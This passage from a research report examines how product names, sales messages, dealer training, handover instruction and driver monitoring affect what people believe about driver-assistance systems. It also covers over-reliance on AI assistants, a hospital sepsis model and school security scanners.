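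The survey also shows that a name can mislead fewer people without informing more of them. Only 26% were wrong about how much attention drivers must give when using Ford's BlueCruise, compared with 42% for Autopilot. But 47% had no idea about BlueCruise, and fewer people got it right (27%) than got Autopilot right (35%). Among people who gave a definite answer, about half were wrong about BlueCruise and 55% about Autopilot, so much of BlueCruise's apparent advantage came from people who admitted they didn't know. Admitting this is probably safer than false confidence because it gives people a reason to ask, but the dealer or the manual still has to supply the answer.

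Here too, the results don't support Tesla's claim that experience corrects people's mistakes. Of those who had driven with some form of driver assistance, 50% were wrong about the attention Autopilot needs, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Those with experience were also more than three times as likely to think an Autopilot driver may use a hand-held phone (21% against 6%). This doesn't prove that experience causes mistakes, because most of the experience was probably with simpler features in other cars, and Moss and colleagues found that men and younger people were more likely both to have it and to be wrong.

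### Labels for chatbots and other AI

Experiments on other kinds of AI are easier to run, because researchers can give everyone the same software and change only the description. Pranav Khadpe, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues did something similar in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). They gave 260 users differing descriptions of a conversational agent, likening it to, for example, a toddler or an experienced professional. People secretly played the agent, without knowing which description each user had seen.

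Users who expected an AI agent to be less competent rated it more highly after using it and were keener to use it again. Before trying an agent, however, people were more drawn to those that sounded competent. A seller who needs only one sale therefore has a reason to exaggerate an agent's competence, while a maker that depends on monthly subscriptions may lose customers by doing so.

A description can also affect trust in a chatbot. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues told each participant that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness, empathy and effectiveness* (2023), they report that people who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy and thought it performed better, although the AI was the same whatever they had been told. The effect was stronger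 with a more sophisticated model.

Markus Langer and colleagues described the same decision-making systems as "artificial intelligence", "algorithms" or "computer programs", among other terms. Their paper *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022) found that even the choice of general term changed how complex people thought the systems were and how far they trusted them.

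These studies measured impressions rather than over-reliance. None tested whether a product name makes people accept more wrong answers, or whether people check software's work less when it is called an "agent" instead of an "assistant". A company could test this cheaply by showing new users different welcome screens and counting how many planted errors each group caught.

### Name, message, design or buyer?

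A system's name clearly affects what people believe about it when they know nothing else. The share of people who thought hands-off driving was safe was 15 to 27 percentage points higher for the name "Autopilot" than for the three other names with exact figures available, although Autopilot's fame probably explains some of the difference. The evidence that a name still affects regular users is much weaker, since users of both Autopilot and Super Cruise were overconfident.

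The full sales message, including the name, changes beliefs about what a car can do even when every statement in it is true. The Maryland experiment is good evidence of this because participants were randomly assigned to the messages. The two groups differed by 40 points on whether the system reacts to vehicles alongside. That was larger than any difference between names in the telephone survey, although the two studies asked about different things. A rule that only requires each sentence in a brochure to be accurate would have allowed both sets of training materials.

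Design is probably the main reason Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users differed so much, but no experiment has confirmed this. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a British evidence review, also found that trust varied with the type of technology, its reliability and the driving conditions.

The buyers' sex and age explain little of that difference. Men made up 68% of the Super Cruise users and 52% of the ProPILOT Assist users. In the British survey, men were seven points more likely than women to think an Autopilot driver may let go of the wheel. If the gap between the sexes is similar among American users, it accounts for about one of the 41 points between the two systems. Super Cruise users were also older on average, which should have made them more cautious. Buyers' reasons for choosing the car may matter much more, since people who pay extra for hands-free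 driving probably want to use their hands for something else.

New surveys may update these figures. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026) describes a project on drivers' knowledge and trust that runs until mid-2027. But in another survey of owners, it will be just as hard to separate the effect of the car from differences between the people who chose it.

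Because the maker controls the name, the advertising and the design, knowing which did most of the damage may not matter much for deciding who is responsible. But it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. Changing "Autopilot" to a plainer name should help shoppers, but a driver who has used the system every day for two years may need a car that detects when they look away and makes them stop.

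## Do sellers know the limits, and do they pass them on?

A salesperson can correct some of the misunderstanding a product's name causes, such as the belief that Autopilot drives the car, but only if they know where the system fails and tell the customer. Surveys of buyers give some idea of how often this happens, and researchers have posed as customers to check what salespeople say.

### How many buyers hear anything

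In *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety*, Le Page, Millar and colleagues report an online survey of about 1,000 American car owners in June 2020. Only 33.4% said that a dealer or salesperson had trained them to use their car's driver assistance, and almost half of those had received less than ten minutes of training. Another 27.1% answered "not applicable", presumably because their car had no such features or they had not bought it from a dealer. Among the remaining respondents, 46% said they had received training.

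Dutch buyers seem to have done better. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues surveyed more than 700 recent car buyers for *How are car buyers and car sellers currently informed about ADAS?* ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems, which range from blind-spot warnings to Level 2. Almost a quarter of the buyers had received no information about these systems, according to The Next Web's *ADAS tech remains a blind spot for independent car sellers* (2020). Among used-car buyers, the figure was 34%. Those who did receive information heard mainly about basic operation and not about limits.

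In Britain, 40% of people surveyed by the consultancy DG Cities said they had received too little information when they bought their car. Autocar's *Quarter of motorists unhappy with ADAS as 'trust gap' widens*, published in mid-2025, does not give the sample size.

These results differ less than they seem to, because the surveys asked about different things. A two-minute chat in the showroom counts as information but hardly as training, and whether it was sufficient depends on what the buyer wanted to know.

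A newer American survey is more useful because it covers what sellers talked about. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) questioned 3,466 drivers in August and September 2025 for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They focused on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, and lane centring, which steers continuously. Level 2 systems combine the two. The table gives the share of buyers who remembered the seller mentioning each point.

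| What the seller told them | Adaptive cruise, new car | Adaptive cruise, used car | Lane centring, new car | Lane centring, used car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car has the feature | 67% | 54% | 64% | 52% |
| How to turn it on and off | 34% | 23% | 22% | 15% |
| What conditions it needs | 15% | 9% | 14% | 7% |
| When it may not work as expected | 12% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Nothing | 13% | 25% | 14% | 25% |

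New-car buyers were almost three times as likely to learn how to switch on adaptive cruise control as to learn when it might not work properly. Sellers also praised the feature much more often than they criticised it. About 47% of new-car buyers heard a positive opinion of it, 4% a mixed one and 1% a purely negative one.

The respondents came from an online panel, so they don't represent all American drivers. Some had bought their car up to five years earlier, so buyers may have forgotten limits that sellers mentioned. But forgetting would explain the whole gap only if buyers forgot what sellers said about the limits much more often than what they said about the switches.

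People who rent a car hear even less. Among renters whose car had adaptive cruise control, 78% used it, but only 19% said anyone had mentioned it, usually in passing. People who borrowed a car from a friend or relative were twice as likely to hear something about the feature. Someone lending their own car may well worry more than a rental clerk about how it is driven.

### What sellers know themselves

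Boelhouwer and colleagues also surveyed Dutch car sellers. Nearly 40% had not received enough information about the driver assistance in the cars they sold, according to The Next Web. The problem was mostly among independent sellers, of whom 59% had received little or no information, compared with fewer than 9% of manufacturer-owned dealers.

Independent sellers have a harder job than a Volkswagen dealer because they may need to know the systems of a dozen brands, across several model years of each. Dutch independents often had to ask other dealers, wholesalers or the manufacturer, and the answers could be inconsistent or out of date. The independents wanted an industry body to keep one database covering every maker.

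Even new-car dealers complain about how much the systems vary. Robert O'Koniewski of the Massachusetts dealers' association told GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that "an airbag's an airbag" and that automatic braking should be just as standardized. He also said that makers differed widely in how they trained dealers' staff.

### Undercover in Boston

Surveys depend on what buyers remember and what sellers admit. Researchers from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided both problems by posing as customers. They visited 18 dealerships around Boston in spring 2016, according to Consumerist's *Car Dealers Aren’t Great At Explaining New Safety Features To Buyers* (2017). *Case Study of Today’s Automotive Dealerships* (Reimer, McAnulty and colleagues, 2017) describes the visits, which covered six brands.

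The quality varied widely between dealerships. Subaru's staff were well trained and had printed and digital material to show customers. Ford and Chevrolet dealerships performed worst. In a few cases, salespeople gave plainly false information about safety-critical systems.

One of these errors concerned a park-assist system. A salesperson told the researchers that the car would do everything and that they could keep their foot off the brake. Hillary Abraham, one of the researchers, told GBH that drivers using such a system typically have to brake for themselves, or the car will hit the one behind or in front.

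Of the 17 salespeople the team graded, six explained the systems thoroughly, seven satisfactorily and four poorly (Grozev, Rowe and colleagues, 2026, *The presentation of intelligent speed assistance systems in car showrooms*). The six best had extensive online training and had practised with the systems, while the four worst had only trained online. Training could plausibly explain the difference in performance, but with so few people, the difference could easily come from the brands they worked for.

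### Undercover in the makers' own stores

In *Do Salespersons Tell the Truth of ADAS?*, Yan, Gu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus studied salespeople who work directly for carmakers. They posed as buyers at the direct-sale stores of six makers known in China for advanced driver assistance. For each brand, they recorded two salespeople in the store and one on a demonstration drive, 18 in total. They told the salespeople about the study afterwards and asked for their consent.

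Ten of the 18 used misleading terms for Level 2 systems, including "autonomous driving", "L2.5" and "L2.999". Someone who calls a car "L2.999" probably knows that Level 3 is where the driver may stop watching the road, and wants the customer to think the car is almost there. But the driver has the same duty to supervise in every Level 2 car.

Only five of the salespeople said clearly that the system was an aid and that the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Fourteen mentioned that the car sounds an alarm if the driver lets go of the wheel, but eight said the alarm was only there to comply with traffic rules. A customer who accepts that explanation will probably see the alarm as a nuisance and may look for ways to avoid triggering it.

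Twelve salespeople said customers could get training at delivery and watch videos online. Just three stressed teaching customers about critical situations in which the system may struggle and how to take over safely.

Direct sale therefore didn't solve the problem in these stores. The Dutch figures suggest that sellers who belong to a manufacturer are better informed, but the Guangzhou visits suggest that they may still give customers a flattering account. A maker can train its own staff more easily than an independent dealer's, but that training can cover how to sell as well as what the limits are.

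### How far to trust small samples

Eighteen conversations are too few to establish how common a fault is. If the Guangzhou salespeople had been a random sample, the five who clearly explained the driver's role would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 13% to 51%. But the researchers chose the stores, and three people selling the same brand have probably had the same training. Boston's ranking of brands is even less reliable because it rests on an average of three dealerships per brand.

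The undercover visits are better evidence that serious errors happen at all. One salesperson wrongly promising that a car will brake is enough to show that a dealership's training doesn't reliably prevent dangerous mistakes.

The researchers also never bought a car on these visits, so they didn't see what staff tell customers at delivery, when the explanation may be longer. Other evidence suggests that explanations at delivery aren't much better. NL Times (2019) reported that the Dutch Safety Board had concluded that buyers heard too little about limitations at delivery and often heard nothing about later software updates.

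Autocar's reporter got more encouraging results at four British new-car dealers and a used-car supermarket. Volkswagen's salesperson correctly explained that the systems assist the driver rather than replace them, and Mini's gave an impressively detailed account. Vauxhall's couldn't explain how lane centring differs from lane keeping, which steers only when the car drifts towards a line. The person at the supermarket didn't know the term ADAS but found the car's main systems on its list of features. Five visits prove little about British dealers in general, but they show that some salespeople can explain the systems competently.

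### Customers often have to ask

*Salesperson knowledge of teen-specific vehicle safety features* (Weast, Jenness and De Leonardis, 2021), an American study for IIHS, measured how much prompting salespeople needed to mention systems that help parents supervise a teenager's driving. Two researchers posed as the parents of a new driver and spoke to 40 salespeople from four brands. They began with general remarks about their teenager and gave stronger hints as the conversation went on.

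Thirty salespeople mentioned their brand's system, but usually only after a fairly pointed hint, and their explanations were often vague. None reported training specifically on these features.

These systems are simpler than Level 2 automation, and the study was about useful features rather than dangerous limits. If anything, that should have made the salespeople more forthcoming, because a safety feature is easy to sell to a worried parent. Buyers are less likely to ask about a limit, since they may not know it exists.

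Grozev and colleagues found a similar gap between what sellers and buyers report about intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or reduces the car's power. All 12 British salespeople they interviewed said they presented the system to customers. But of 48 people who had bought a car with the power-reducing version, only eight remembered a salesperson presenting it, 19 said nobody had, and 21 couldn't remember.

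The salespeople volunteered for an interview on this subject and were keen on the technology, so they were probably better than average. The buyers almost certainly bought their cars from other salespeople. Still, the contrast between the two groups is a good reason not to judge showrooms by what salespeople say about themselves.

### Why the limits get left out

Lack of training is the obvious explanation for why dealers struggled. MIT News reports that Abraham, one of the MIT researchers, named it along with high staff turnover and the expectation of more work after the sale. Turnover makes training less worthwhile, because a dealership may pay to teach someone who leaves within the year.

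Most American car salespeople may now get some training in driver assistance. Researchers telephoned 26 dealerships for the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) and interviewed ten salespeople, each in a different state. Nine had received training, mostly through the manufacturer's online modules, and most had also tried the features in a car. The training was usually compulsory, and some salespeople could not work on the showroom floor if their certificates lapsed. At some dealerships, however, they could still sell used cars, and used-car buyers are already told the least about these features.

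The salespeople willing to talk may have been better trained than the rest, so nine out of ten is probably too high. They said their training covered how to use the features, which versions of a car include them, and how to demonstrate and sell them. Only one said it emphasised the driver's need to keep paying attention. The interviewers didn't ask specifically about limits, so other courses may have included them. Even so, their accounts fit what buyers remember, which is plenty about the features and little about when they fail.

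The National Academies interviewers asked only about training, so their work can't show how much pay or fear of losing a sale matters. The evidence on those motives is indirect. Sellers who give opinions mostly give favorable ones, and one of the British buyers told Grozev and colleagues that customers may stop listening because they suspect "an add-on sale", a suspicion that makes it harder for even an honest salesperson to be heard.

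Sellers may also overestimate the risk of losing a sale by explaining a feature's limits. In the survey by Mason and colleagues, 48% of people who bought a new car with adaptive cruise control said the feature had not influenced their decision, so a frank account of its limits would have been unlikely to put them off. The risk is greater with an expensive option such as Tesla's FSD, because the seller is selling the feature itself.

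Time is a more practical constraint. The owner of a used-car dealership told Autocar that it was unrealistic to expect an explanation at handover, "when the customer has so much else to absorb". The owner also worried that a dealer who trained customers could be liable if one of them crashed. Buyers seem more patient than this dealer assumes. In a survey by Mason and colleagues, about nine in ten respondents wanted to learn about a new car's systems when buying it, and nearly half of those said they would spend more than 15 minutes on it. People are often more diligent in surveys than when they pick up a new car, but many would presumably accept more explanation than they get now.

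Balázs Csuvár of DG Cities told Autocar that there was "no marketing gain" for carmakers in improving how people understand these systems, and that nobody was clearly responsible for it.

### Specialists, codes and screens

BMW dealerships in the Boston study separated explaining from selling by having staff known as "geniuses", whose job was to teach customers about the technology. This should help with several of the problems above, because a specialist can learn the systems properly and has less reason to hide a weakness. Reimer and colleagues called the arrangement potentially innovative, but that judgement doesn't show what BMW's customers learned.

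A specialist could also see the customer again a few weeks after delivery, when the customer has driven the car and has better questions. The dealership would have to pay for this staff time without income from a new sale. One of the British salespeople followed up more cheaply by recording videos that show how speed assistance works and sending them to customers after the purchase.

More formal teaching may be worthwhile. Mason and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Lubkowski and colleagues of 223 employees of an American company whose cars had driver assistance. Three quarters said the dealership had trained them, but only a sixth of those had received formal training, while the rest got a quick overview from a salesperson. Those with formal training rated it higher for accuracy and value. However, there were only about 28 of them, and their ratings don't show how much they remembered.

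Britain's Motor Ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and its member dealers, now requires those dealers to explain driver assistance at handover. Its managing director, Bill Fennell, said members only have to give guidance and may refer customers to information elsewhere. This addresses dealers' fear of liability, but a dealer could also comply by pointing to the manual.

*Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers*, from IIHS, suggests relying less on sellers by having the car's own screen tell drivers which features they have and play a short video about each.

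### Hospitals and schools as buyers

Unlike someone choosing a car, organisations that buy AI can often test the product on their own cases. The best-known example is a test of a model that Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells to warn hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at their own hospital.

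Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's documentation gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

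Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Adjusting the alert level would change how many patients the model missed, but not the 0.63, which is calculated across all alert levels. If a model needs tuning before it works well, buyers need to know that at handover as much as they need to know its accuracy.

A hospital could have discovered the problem without a study this large, because reviewing a few dozen known sepsis cases would be enough to notice that a model was missing most of them. Buyers can therefore catch a big exaggeration about a common error with fairly little work. Pieces's claim is harder to check because it concerns very rare errors.

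Schools have also bought AI based on claims they could have tested. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv, which makes AI security scanners, had misled customers by claiming that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student used in a stabbing at a school in 2022, yet stopped people for carrying laptops and water bottles. The settlement required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. Before signing, a few staff could have learned a good deal in an afternoon by carrying test objects through a scanner.

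Both cases involved claims by the maker, so they are weak evidence about independent resellers. But a reseller that has never run the software on a customer's data can hardly know more about its accuracy than the maker has disclosed. An organisation can protect itself by requiring a trial on its own records before paying and by specifying in the contract what happens if the results fall short, while a family buying a car has only a test drive to go on.

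## Does instruction at handover last?

Suppose a salesperson explains that the car may not brake for a stationary lorry, and the buyer understands. Whether this prevents a crash a year later depends on whether the buyer remembers the warning and is watching the road when the lorry appears. Experiments on driver training measure different things, including knowledge, trust and driving, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

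### Limits that drivers never meet

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems of Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany tested how the effect of an explanation changes once people start driving. In their experiment, 51 people in three matched groups used the same adaptive cruise control, but each group read a different description of it. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the experiment.

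Every participant drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks, with a visual task to work on while driving. Beggiato used the task to measure attention, reasoning that drivers who expected trouble would do less of it.

Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a problem was likely. Drivers given the incomplete description did so only after encountering the problem once. Drivers who had read about non-existent problems were already less watchful for them on the second drive, and tended to drop them from their mental models.

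Forgetting a false warning does no harm, but a driver can't tell it from a true warning about a rare event, because in both cases nothing happens for months. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the same fading on real roads, where the warnings were true. Fifteen people read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning levelled off after the fifth drive, about three and a half hours of driving. They tended to forget the limits they hadn't encountered, so drivers may forget exactly the failures they haven't practised handling.

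The simulator results should also reassure sellers who worry that talking about limits will put customers off. Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, but fell and didn't recover among those given the flattering description. Even the overcritical description lowered trust only at first.

### Six months of ownership

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed Americans who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The 37 who finished the study answered the same questions about the system six times in six months. Their average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, though chance could plausibly explain the improvement. Their confidence in their answers rose much more clearly, from 70.6% to 84.1%.

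Most owners knew from the start what the system was for. They knew less about its limits, and after six months they still got about a third of the questions about them wrong. Twelve of the 37 owners finished with weak knowledge and high confidence. Their scores had fallen slightly since the first week, while their confidence had risen by 18.5 points. The researchers formed this group using the final scores, which makes a decline more likely to appear. The mismatch at the end is still worrying, because owners who think they already know what is in the manual have little reason to open it.

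Carney and colleagues also compared the owners with drivers from an earlier simulator study of 78 people, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies on safety and performance*. In that study, a modest amount of information produced large differences in understanding and then in driving. Its well-informed drivers outscored the owners and reacted faster to a slow motorcycle that the system missed. A short lesson therefore seems to teach more about limits than six months of ownership, but the comparison can't show how much of the well-informed drivers' lead would have remained after six months of ownership.

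### Manuals, tablets, videos and simulators

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, compared three kinds of lesson on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They randomly assigned 36 beginners to read extracts from owners' manuals, study an illustrated summary on a tablet, or practise handling eight likely failures in a simulator. Everyone took a quiz before the lesson, straight after it and about a week later.

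The manual, the tablet lesson and the simulator practice all worked. Manual readers' scores on the multiple-choice questions rose by 49 percentage points and were still 46 points above their starting level a week later. The tablet group at first gained 18 points more than the manual readers. After a week the difference was 14 points, which was no longer statistically significant with only 12 people in each group. Practising in the simulator was no better than reading, which is surprising given how often people recommend hands-on training.

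The manual's good result probably depends on the setting. The researchers had participants read the relevant pages, which most owners never do. Participants also took the last quiz right after driving with the real systems for about 37 minutes, which may have refreshed their memories.

The tablet group also switched the systems on about 1.4 times as often as the manual readers during that drive. Zhang and colleagues count this as safer engagement, but it could equally mean that the drivers switched the systems off more often. The figure doesn't show whether they would have noticed a failure in time.

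Training has had weaker effects on driving itself. In *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology* (2019), Manser, Noble and colleagues gave 30 drivers aged 55 or older a video, an instructor's demonstration or no training. Neither form of training improved how well drivers kept their distance from the car in front. But the researchers measured this during manual driving, so the result is weak evidence of how drivers would handle a failure.

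Ebnali and colleagues found that the benefit of an introduction soon disappeared. They gave 84 first-time users of a simulated Level 3 car either no introduction, a video or one of two virtual-reality tours. All the introductions helped with the first takeover, but only the tour with a steering wheel and pedals improved its quality. After three takeover requests, the other groups had caught up and all performed about equally well. In this simulator, people could learn safely from their first failure, and an alarm sounded beforehand. A Level 2 driver may get no alarm, and the first failure may cause a crash, so an introduction that helps only once could still be well worth giving.

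The National Academies reviewed 44 studies of training for driver assistance and could not establish when to provide it, how long it should last or how often to repeat it. Only four of the studies tested people both before and after the training. Many tested them only after they had also used the system, so it is hard to separate the effect of the training from that of the driving. Only about half the training covered the systems' limits. There is no validated test of a driver's mental model, so a score of 75% in one study may mean something quite different in another.

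### Knowing a limit and acting on it

Users' knowledge of a system seems to matter when it fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* that users' mental models influenced how they reacted to a failure, but their trust in the system did not.

But better knowledge doesn't always produce a faster reaction. In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021) tested 18 drivers in a simulator and gave half of them a display that drew boxes around everything the car had detected. The car could recognise other cars but not motorcycles or traffic cones. Drivers with the display understood better that the car would miss a motorcycle. They didn't intervene any sooner in an emergency, and some said they had been looking at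 the display when the danger appeared.

Drivers' attention also slips over time after training. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, trained 30 beginners to use a Level 2 car and then lent them one for six to eight weeks of commuting. At first, they seemed to pay more attention with the system on than off. By the end, they paid less attention on easy roads when using the system, triggered more warnings and said they were more comfortable not watching it closely.

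Some of this may have had little to do with the automation. The drivers also did more things unrelated to driving when it was off, perhaps because they had got used to the car. They did use the system less on more demanding roads, which was sensible.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) found a larger change in a smaller study, which followed ten people who drove a Volvo for a month. According to the corrected figures, drivers using the car's Level 2 system were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for the exact multiples to mean much, but the direction matches what Strayer and colleagues found.

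In Singer and Jenness's experiment in Maryland, half an hour of uneventful driving weakened the effect of careful training. This suggests that instruction at handover can start to lose its effect on the first trip, and that later safe trips can weaken it further.

### Making the driver pay attention

A car can also monitor its driver, sound an alarm when they stop paying attention and eventually lock them out of the system. Because this doesn't depend on anyone's memory, it works as well long after handover as on the first day, and it also works for someone who has borrowed the car and never had a lesson.

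To measure how drivers respond to such a system, IIHS lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. In a month they drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. The drivers clearly learned something, because the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64% from the first week to the fourth.

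The drivers had learned how to satisfy the sensor. The rate of first reminders rose by 26%, and around those reminders drivers looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before. At the time, Autopilot detected attention only through small forces on the steering wheel. About half the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so drivers learned to nudge it whether or not they were watching the road.

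Lockouts had mixed results too. Sixteen warnings ended with Autopilot shutting the driver out for the rest of the trip, and 12 of those involved the same person. George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, also kept getting locked out in the months before the fatal crash. A lockout stops misuse for the rest of a trip, but these two drivers don't seem to have learned to use the system differently.

A camera that watches the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but many users of Super Cruise, which has such a camera, admitted looking away. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. In April 2024 the regulator NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed.

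Even perfect monitoring would not change what a driver believes the car can do. A driver who watches the road only to avoid an alarm may still expect the car to brake for a stationary lorry, and so brake too late. They will also hold that belief when they drive a rental car with weaker monitoring. Instruction and monitoring therefore address different parts of the problem, and a British evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, recommends both.

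A car could combine them by explaining a limit when the driver approaches a place where it matters. Greatbatch and colleagues tested whether people would accept such lessons. They sent drivers on a 107-mile trip and offered half of them short interactive lessons along the way. More than 80% of those drivers completed most or all of the lessons, although nobody had told them to. The researchers chose quiet stretches of road for the lessons, which a carmaker would find harder to do everywhere. They didn't test whether the lessons improved driving.

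### Do warnings change how people use AI assistants?

Experiments on AI assistants usually last a single online session, so they show a warning's immediate effect on people, not what they remember later. In one such experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw a language model's advice and could then change their answer. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and others saw advice that didn't state the answer outright.

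These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. A warning that makes people reject good advice along with bad may leave them no better off. This is a serious problem for the permanent warning under a chatbot's text box.

Warnings that vary with the answer have worked better. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, tested them with 404 people answering medical questions. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance.

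In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people research products with an AI search tool. Colour-coding the doubtful parts of its answers helped participants notice errors and make better decisions.

Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two ways in which users' judgement of a model's answers falls short of the model's own. Users' confidence in the answers is higher than the model's (the calibration gap), and users are worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (the discrimination gap). A general disclaimer can narrow only the calibration gap, by making users less confident.

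### Why an average accuracy isn't enough

Users also can't tell from a published accuracy figure which answers to doubt. Suppose someone has 100 questions, 80 routine and 20 specialised. For each one, they can accept the assistant's answer or spend time researching the question themselves.

| Kind of question | Number | Assistant gets right | User gets right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 78 | 64 |
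| Specialised | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 80 |

If the maker truthfully advertises 90% accuracy, a user who would get only 80% right alone should accept every answer. Ten of the 100 answers will then be wrong, eight of them on specialised questions, where the user would have done better without the assistant.

If the maker instead explains that the assistant is weak on specialised questions, the user can research those 20 and accept the rest. They then get 78 + 16 = 94 right. Even if they mistake five of the specialised questions for routine ones, they get 93 right on average.

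Suppose an update makes the assistant perfect on routine questions but no better on specialised ones. Its average accuracy rises to 92%, which gives the user even more reason to accept every answer. A user who does so will still get eight specialised questions wrong.

Experiments support this kind of explanation, although most involve systems simpler than a modern chatbot. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong told people how well an AI performed on particular types of cases, such as certain kinds of fake reviews. Across studies with 225 people, these descriptions could help participants spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was strong.

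In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used software to find groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little. It then taught people about each group through practice examples with feedback. This training improved people's accuracy by about 5% when they used an AI to look for traffic lights in poor-quality images. Without the training, advice on when to trust the AI made people perform worse. The training was less effective when people answered general-knowledge questions with ChatGPT, perhaps because its explanations already gave them some idea of when to trust it.

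AI tools can also change behaviour without teaching anything, much as driver monitoring does. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One design had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. Designs of this kind reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. A company that depends on monthly subscriptions will probably hesitate to add such designs.

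### The untested quiz

No published trial appears to have compared drivers who had to pass a short quiz before switching on a Level 2 system with drivers who didn't. Researchers have often used quizzes to measure learning. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' experiment took the same quiz three times, so nobody can tell whether taking it helped them learn. The owners in Carney and colleagues' study took a quiz six times, and practice may explain some of their small improvement.

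There is good reason to think a quiz could help. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke showed in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006) that recalling something strengthens memory of it. Students who read a passage and then wrote down what they remembered recalled 56% of it a week later, compared with 42% for students who read it twice. But a quiz has to make people recall what they will need later. Tesla's Dutch quiz doesn't ask drivers to recall any limits, so this research gives little support to the quiz as it stands.

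The evidence is better for explanations that name the situations in which a system fails. Such explanations have improved drivers' knowledge for at least a week. In a study on the road, Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers' knowledge of the limits they had encountered lasted about two months, while their knowledge of other limits tended to fade. Specific warnings and lessons have improved AI users' decisions within one session, but none of the experiments above tested people again weeks later.

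Tesla could test a better quiz fairly cheaply, because its cars already monitor drivers and can show them questions. It could randomly give some new users the current quiz, others a harder one about the system's failures, and a third group the harder quiz plus a new question every month. After six months, it could compare what the groups remembered and how often they looked away from the road.
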